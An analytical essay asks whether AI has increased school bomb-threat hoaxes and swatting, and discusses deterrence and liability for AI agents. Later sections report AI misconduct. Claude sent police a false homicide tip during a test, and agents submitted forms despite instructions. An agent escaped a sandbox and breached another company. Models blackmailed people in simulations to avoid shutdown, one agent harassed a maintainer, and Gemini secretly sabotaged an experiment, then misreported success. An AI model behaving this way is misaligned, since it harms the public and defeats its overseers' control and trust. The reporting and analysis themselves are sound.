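Colorado sheriffs attributed the calls to AI, according to a summary of a local television report in Ground News' *AI-generated robocalls threaten 14 Colorado schools, prompting lockdowns* (2026). The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center wrote only of a "possible link", and neither gives a reason. Staff at one of the schools decided to evacuate after finding a message from someone who claimed to have planted explosives and to be planning a shooting, according to the City of Alamosa's *Bomb Threat and Active Shooter Threat to Alamosa High School* (2026).

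Two weeks later, schools in Laramie County, Wyoming, received a voicemail bomb threat that a county official said sounded computer-generated, with "a foreign accent and a robotic voice cover", according to Cowboy State Daily's *High Schools Across Wyoming Received Automated Bomb Threats On Wednesday* (2026). The official at least gave a reason for suspecting a computer, but the description would fit a man speaking through a voice changer equally well. The authorities quickly concluded that the call came from abroad and was not credible, but they still searched the schools with a dog.

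Kentucky's state police described the school bomb threats only as a suspected robocall campaign (Compton, 2026, *Wave of school bomb threats rocks Kentucky amid suspected robocall scheme*). Hoax calls had closed zoos around the country the Friday before, and high schools near Philadelphia had received similar threats on the Monday.

The firmest attribution to AI came from Georgia. WSB-TV reported that Will Schofield, superintendent of schools in Hall County, wrote that state investigators were "corroborating with the FBI that this is certainly AI-generated". The sheriff of neighbouring Jackson County referred only to "something like an AI-generated call". Neither man described any technical evidence, though investigators may well have had some, perhaps from a phone company or a voice service.

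*One Dearborn school evacuated after bomb threats hit multiple schools* (Ford, 2026) describes the threats in Michigan as automated robocalls that police and the FBI did not find credible.

Recordings described as "AI" in one state's news and as "robocalls" in another's may be the same kind of recording. None of these accounts describes a voice that answered questions or adapted to the person who picked up. The callers left voicemails or had a machine read a script, as hoaxers did in 2016. If AI generated the speech, it replaced an older speech program and left the rest of the scheme unchanged.

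### More places at once, or more disruption from each call?

Waves of hoax calls have not clearly grown. In Colorado, threats reached Boulder High School and schools in at least ten other places on 22 February 2023, according to KUNC's *Boulder High School students safe after very scary call* (2023). Many of the calls came from a single TextNow number, and several arrived in alphabetical order by school. The Gazette (2024) reported another mass threat against the state's schools in January 2024, when synagogues around Denver and Boulder also received bomb threats. Colorado's 2026 wave reached 11 to 14 schools and was about the size of the 2023 one. Vermont's 2026 wave was probably smaller than its 2023 one. VTDigger reports that 20 school districts locked down after simultaneous hoax calls in 2023, compared with seven schools threatened in June 2026. A decade earlier, recorded calls had reached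 53 schools in one day.

The 2023 waves are an imperfect pre-AI baseline because some of the callers may already have used AI voices. Boulder Valley's school district believes one of them did.

The FBI thinks hoaxers now coordinate more. Its August 2026 notice attributes recent incidents to a larger effort to target many places at once, but gives no numbers. The notice also doesn't list synthetic voices as a warning sign, which would be strange if the bureau thought they were driving the change. The FBI may have left them out because a warning about robotic voices would lead people to trust natural-sounding ones.

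Emails reached far more schools at once in November 2026, but bulk senders could have done the same before AI.

It is harder to tell whether each hoax now causes more disruption, because much depends on things other than the voice. The Georgia calls, which investigators believe were linked, had very different effects in neighbouring counties. In Jackson County, the messages were waiting before lessons began, and deputies had six schools to search. The superintendent, Philip Brown, cancelled classes across the district for the day because he did not think there would be enough time left to bring pupils in safely and feed them. Cherokee Bluff High School, in Hall County, got its call after the day had started, evacuated briefly and then let everyone back in.

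Beau Woods, a cybersecurity specialist, told WSB-TV that AI will make such calls faster and easier and lower the bar for people without technical skill. His prediction is reasonable, and newcomers are the right group to examine for an effect because they gain the most from the tools. But counting them would require identifying the callers, who remain unknown in most of these cases.

### Why nobody can isolate AI's effect

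Agencies do not agree on what to count. The Public Safety Threat Alliance found that call centres file swatting under labels such as "false alarm", "misuse of emergency lines" or "terroristic harassment". A centre that adopts a separate swatting code would record a sudden rise in swatting, even if the calls were no more frequent than before.

The records are also scattered. In the survey, 598 respondents said they report incidents to local investigators, but only 152 said they tell the FBI and 99 a state homeland security team. Another 277 said that no central authority or outside agency tracks their data. The federal bomb-threat database is also incomplete, because federal agencies must report to it but state and local agencies can choose whether to. In 2022, ATF had 2,004 partner agencies contributing to the database, while the country had roughly 18,000 police agencies.

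Measuring AI's effect also requires knowing what would have happened without it. That is harder than getting better records, because the tools became available almost everywhere at about the same time. The booter researchers could compare Britain, which had the warning adverts, with the United States, but there is no similar American state without chatbots to use as a comparison for hoaxes.

One way round this would be to compare hoaxes that AI can help with hoaxes that it can't. A note left in a school toilet gains nothing from a synthetic voice, but it responds to many of the same motives as a phone call, such as imitation after a shooting. The effect on calls would then be roughly

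(calls after ÷ calls before) ÷ (notes after ÷ notes before)

As an invented example, if calls rose from 100 to 150 while notes rose from 100 to 120, there would be 25 per cent more calls than the trend in notes would predict (1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25). Klinger and Klinger separated notes from other threats in 2015–16, so such a count is feasible.

Comparing calls with notes would be an imperfect test. Pupils write most of the notes, while many callers are strangers in another state or country, and arresting one prolific caller would reduce calls but not notes. News about AI hoaxes might also prompt people who had never used AI to phone in threats. But a large effect should still be visible, and the comparison would be far better than looking at a single trend.

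### What the counts can rule out

A national wave of hoaxes did not require AI. The September 2022 calls came before ChatGPT's release, and recorded bomb threats had already been climbing that year.

It is also very unlikely that American bomb threats increased sharply between 2023 and 2025. The number recorded fell from about 3,210 to 2,103. If the true number had doubled over those two years, the share that gets recorded would have had to drop by 67 per cent, and for a tenfold increase, by 93 per cent. Reporting may have slackened, but it is hard to believe that it fell that much for bomb threats while reports of suspicious packages held steady.

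A modest effect from AI could easily go unnoticed in the same figures. If AI had added 10 per cent to the number of threats in 2025 while arrests and fading interest cut it by 40 per cent, the total would still have fallen by about a third. If AI increased only live swatting calls, or only hoaxes against private homes, which the Alliance found to be the most frequent targets, the increase might not appear in counts of bomb threats or school hoaxes at all.

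The counts also cover only the United States. The federal series ends in December 2025 and the Network's school series ends in summer 2025, so they don't include the calls from Colorado to Dearborn and can't show a rise that began in 2026.

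## Does deterrence work when an AI agent sends the threat?

The sceptics' argument relies partly on fear of arrest, which the payoff model represents as s·F, the chance of being caught times the severity of the punishment. A person who plays a synthetic voice over the phone still risks arrest, but an AI agent cannot be imprisoned.

How much this weakens deterrence depends on whether a person wanted the message sent, and on whether anyone can stop the agent.

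| Situation | Whom investigators could identify | Who could face punishment | What happens to s·F | Known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person directs an agent | That person, through accounts, payments and logs | That person | F stays the same; s can rise or fall | Investigators suspected agents in the school emails of November 2026, without confirmation |
| An agent causes a false alarm that nobody intended | The company or person running the agent | The same company or person, mainly through lawsuits, fines and bad publicity | It affects how carefully people test and supervise agents, since nobody decides to send a hoax | A false murder tip in Philadelphia, July 2026 |
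| An agent runs outside anyone's control | Perhaps whoever built or released it | Nobody who could call it off | Close to zero, unless the agent has something to lose | None known |

### When a person gives the orders

Using an AI agent to send a threat should not reduce the punishment. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors, according to Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026). Brinsa expects the people who designed the instructions and gave the agent its authority to be held responsible. Someone who told an agent to threaten a school could hardly blame the software if the police could find the instruction.

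The case is harder when the instruction is vaguer. Suppose a pupil asks an agent to get tomorrow's exam postponed, and the agent emails a bomb threat. The pupil never weighed the risk of prison because a bomb threat never occurred to them. Chesterman (2026) argues in *They can book trips and manage work projects* that the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, and that harder questions arise when delegation becomes loss of control.

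Using an AI agent could raise or lower a hoaxer's chance of being caught. An agent can follow a routine for hiding its user's identity without the careless mistakes that let police catch many human callers. But most people use AI through a company's servers, and that company may hold the user's sign-up address, payment card, internet addresses and conversation. An agent that makes phone calls also needs a phone service, which keeps its own records.

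In the earlier invented example, a hoax had an expected gain of $30, cost 10 cents to produce and carried a 1 per cent chance of a punishment worth $2,000, which left the sender $9.90 ahead. Suppose the AI company's records give the police a separate 1 per cent chance of finding the sender. The chance that at least one trail succeeds is

1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 1.99 per cent

The expected punishment rises from $20 to $39.80, and the sender expects to lose $9.90. But if AI also doubles the trigger probability, the payoff becomes $20.10, about twice what it was without AI. That sender would do better without AI only if the total chance of being caught exceeded 2.5 per cent. The two trails may also not be separate, since one false email address and one VPN could hide both.

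### Chatbot records as evidence

Authorities arrested a man in San Antonio over AI chats in which, they say, he threatened to shoot children at Serna Elementary School. WBAP's *Man Arrested After AI Chats Detail Alleged Plan To ‘Shoot Up Kids’* (2026) reports that he faces a felony charge and bail of $250,000.

The alleged threat was in the chat itself, so the case is weaker evidence that the police could trace an anonymous phone call to a chatbot account. The Google search records in the Filion investigation are a closer parallel, although they did not come from a chatbot.

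AI companies can search very large archives. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes searching roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into other people's computer systems. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

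Those transcripts came from Anthropic's own testing and training, not from customers' chats. Still, searching for the exact words of a bomb threat written shortly before a known time would be much easier. The police would first need to guess which company to ask, and that company would need to have kept the conversation.

None of this helps if the sender runs the model on their own computer, which anyone can do by downloading an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the files needed to run it). A small model is good enough, because a bomb threat is only a few sentences long. No company then holds an account or a copy of the prompts, and none can refuse the request or ban the user. Any logs are on the sender's machine, where the police will find them only after identifying the sender by other means.

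A sender who uses a private model still needs an email or phone account to deliver the message. Police can still get that account's records, but this leaves them no better off than they were before AI. Chatbot records are likely to help police catch impulsive people and pupils more often than experienced hoaxers, who have the most reason to use a private model.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

The best-documented false report from an AI agent to the police was an accident. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia's police collect information about unsolved killings, during an automated test by Anthropic. Its task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

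Claude wrote that it might have information about a case. "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," it said, naming a street it had taken from the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page did not describe a culprit. The message asked the police to get in touch if the information was relevant, but Claude left the name and contact fields blank.

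Nobody at the department read the tip. It entered the website's records, but the email that should have alerted staff went to spam, and the tip never reached the Real-Time Crime Center, which vets such information. Anthropic found the submission in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The company shut down the test that day, according to the police, and added a validation step for future tests. It told the police on 7 October and met with them the next day.

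The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the department made the case public on 9 October and called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Police found no sign that anyone had breached their systems. They said their safeguards had limited the harm, but that it was no less serious for an AI system to pose as a person who knew about a homicide.

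On the same day, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which did not name the organizations involved. It listed submitting a sensitive form as one of four categories of unintended behaviour and said the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact". Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) replies that the impact was minimal only because a spam filter in Philadelphia happened to catch the email. That is a fair point about the tip, though a detective who read it would have found an anonymous and very vague sighting.

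The tip shows that an agent can send the police a false first-person account that no human asked for. It claimed no imminent danger and demanded nothing, so it was neither a hoax threat nor attempted extortion. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content for its task. The tip is therefore no evidence that agents are inclined to make hoax threats.

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. That doesn't explain the tip well, because Anthropic's instructions had not ruled out submitting forms. They told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. A person given the same list would probably still have known not to invent a murder witness.

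A clearer rule might not have been enough. In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the last step, but Claude submitted several because it expected another confirmation page. Novaknown relays reports that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, 19 of them in August, while the Philadelphia tip was still undiscovered.

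### Who answers for an accident?

Nobody had decided to send the tip, so fear of punishment could only have made Anthropic more careful beforehand. A company that expects to pay for false alarms has a reason to block its test agents from submitting forms, but that incentive depends on someone tracing the alarms back to the company.

Suppose a safeguard costs $10,000 and would prevent 20 false alarms, each costing responders the $4,600 that police spent at Lakeland Community College. The alarms would cost the public $92,000, so the safeguard is worth buying. But if the company responsible paid only for alarms traced to it, and investigators traced one in 20, it would expect to pay $4,600 and, on that sum alone, would save money by not buying the safeguard. In Philadelphia, police learned who was responsible only because Anthropic told them, and a company that expects to be blamed if it comes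 forward has a reason not to. Rules that require disclosure, or that punish concealment more heavily than the accident, would help counter that incentive.

It is uncertain who would have to pay. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees serious gaps in legal liability for agents' actions, especially for the developers of the underlying models. Responsibility is simpler to assign for Anthropic, which both built the model and ran the test, than when a small business runs an agent on another company's model.

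Punishing the wrong person would deter little. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) warns that if companies name one employee as an agent's "owner", the blame may fall on someone who did not design the system and had little power to stop it. The same article describes a Harvard group's proposal to sort agents as medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves, so that liability falls on whoever controls the agent. That would put pressure on people who can change what the agent does, provided that someone does control it.

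An agent could also make a more alarming false report while trying to help. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which the model GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional company founder who was hiding a payment to himself. In one run, it told a lawyer what it had found and later accurately warned investors not to rely on the founder's figures, although he had told it to stop. An agent that misread a violent short story as a confession could plausibly call the police on its author, though this is conjecture.

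### An agent that nobody controls

The Straits Times reports that an OpenAI agent broke out of a testing environment in 2026 and breached systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was running the test, so there was a company to hold to account, but Stan (2026) writes in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that the law still had no clear answer on who was liable.

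No known hoax threat has come from an AI agent that no owner could stop, so we can only guess how to deter one. Such an agent might still need things that people can take away, such as email accounts, money and rented computers. The F in the formula would then be the value of those things to the agent's goal.

A phone account may be worth little to an agent. If the agent can replace a closed account for $1, even the certainty of losing it deters only hoaxes worth less than $1 to the agent. Stricter identity checks would raise the price of a new account, but they would also make it harder for honest people to get a free phone number. Losing computing access would deter an agent more, unless it had copies running elsewhere.

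Extortion might also be safer for an agent than for a person, because the money would not have to reach a human. An agent could spend cryptocurrency directly on more computing, though the company renting out the computers would still have a record of the customer and could shut them off.

Switching off AI agents would be a form of incapacitation, which works even on a sender who doesn't fear punishment, as it did with Filion. But finding every copy of an agent would be difficult.

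It may matter more that an agent gains nothing from the hoax itself. Many human hoaxers want a thrill, an audience or revenge, but an agent has no obvious reason to want a school evacuated. If the benefit B is zero, the agent has no reason to send a threat, even if the expected penalty s·F is also zero. However, a hoax could still serve another goal, such as raising money, distracting security staff or preventing a shutdown.

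### Blackmail in simulations

Experiments have tested the last of those motives, using blackmail instead of hoaxes. Anthropic's *agentic misalignment* describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor to avoid being shut down. In one run, it found evidence of a fictional executive's affair in company emails and threatened to reveal it. The Jerusalem Post reports that blackmail and similar misconduct occurred in as many as 96 per cent of the scenarios tested, and that other companies' models behaved similarly.

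That percentage comes from scenarios with invented people and companies, so it does not estimate how often models blackmail people in ordinary use. Misconduct was most likely when the model faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Anthropic said it withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that later sent the Philadelphia tip, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the company did not trust the results to represent real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

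Anthropic now believes the blackmail came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and says it has completely removed the behaviour from newer models, Gulf News reports in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Lynch and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, are more cautious and report "substantial progress" on the original blackmail tests.

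At least one agent has tried to coerce someone outside a simulation. Lynch and colleagues recount that a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected code from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The agent tried to embarrass him publicly and did not claim that anyone was in danger.

The blackmail tests also suggest a problem with using shutdown as a punishment. A threat deters an agent only if the agent can avoid the punishment by behaving well. The models in those tests faced shutdown even if they behaved well, so blackmail added no further punishment and gave them a chance to avoid being shut down.

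Even a penalty that an agent can avoid might teach it to hide what it does. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, a model working as a research assistant had objected to an experiment, and the project's leader had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one run, it wrote in its reasoning that cancelling the job openly would alert the team, who would probably restart it, so it replaced the data with zeros and reported success. It admitted this only when the leader asked specific questions about what had run.

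The other 11 models secretly interfered in only one of 220 runs. The researchers had also searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and in 12 of Gemini's 20 runs, its output mentioned that it might be in a test.
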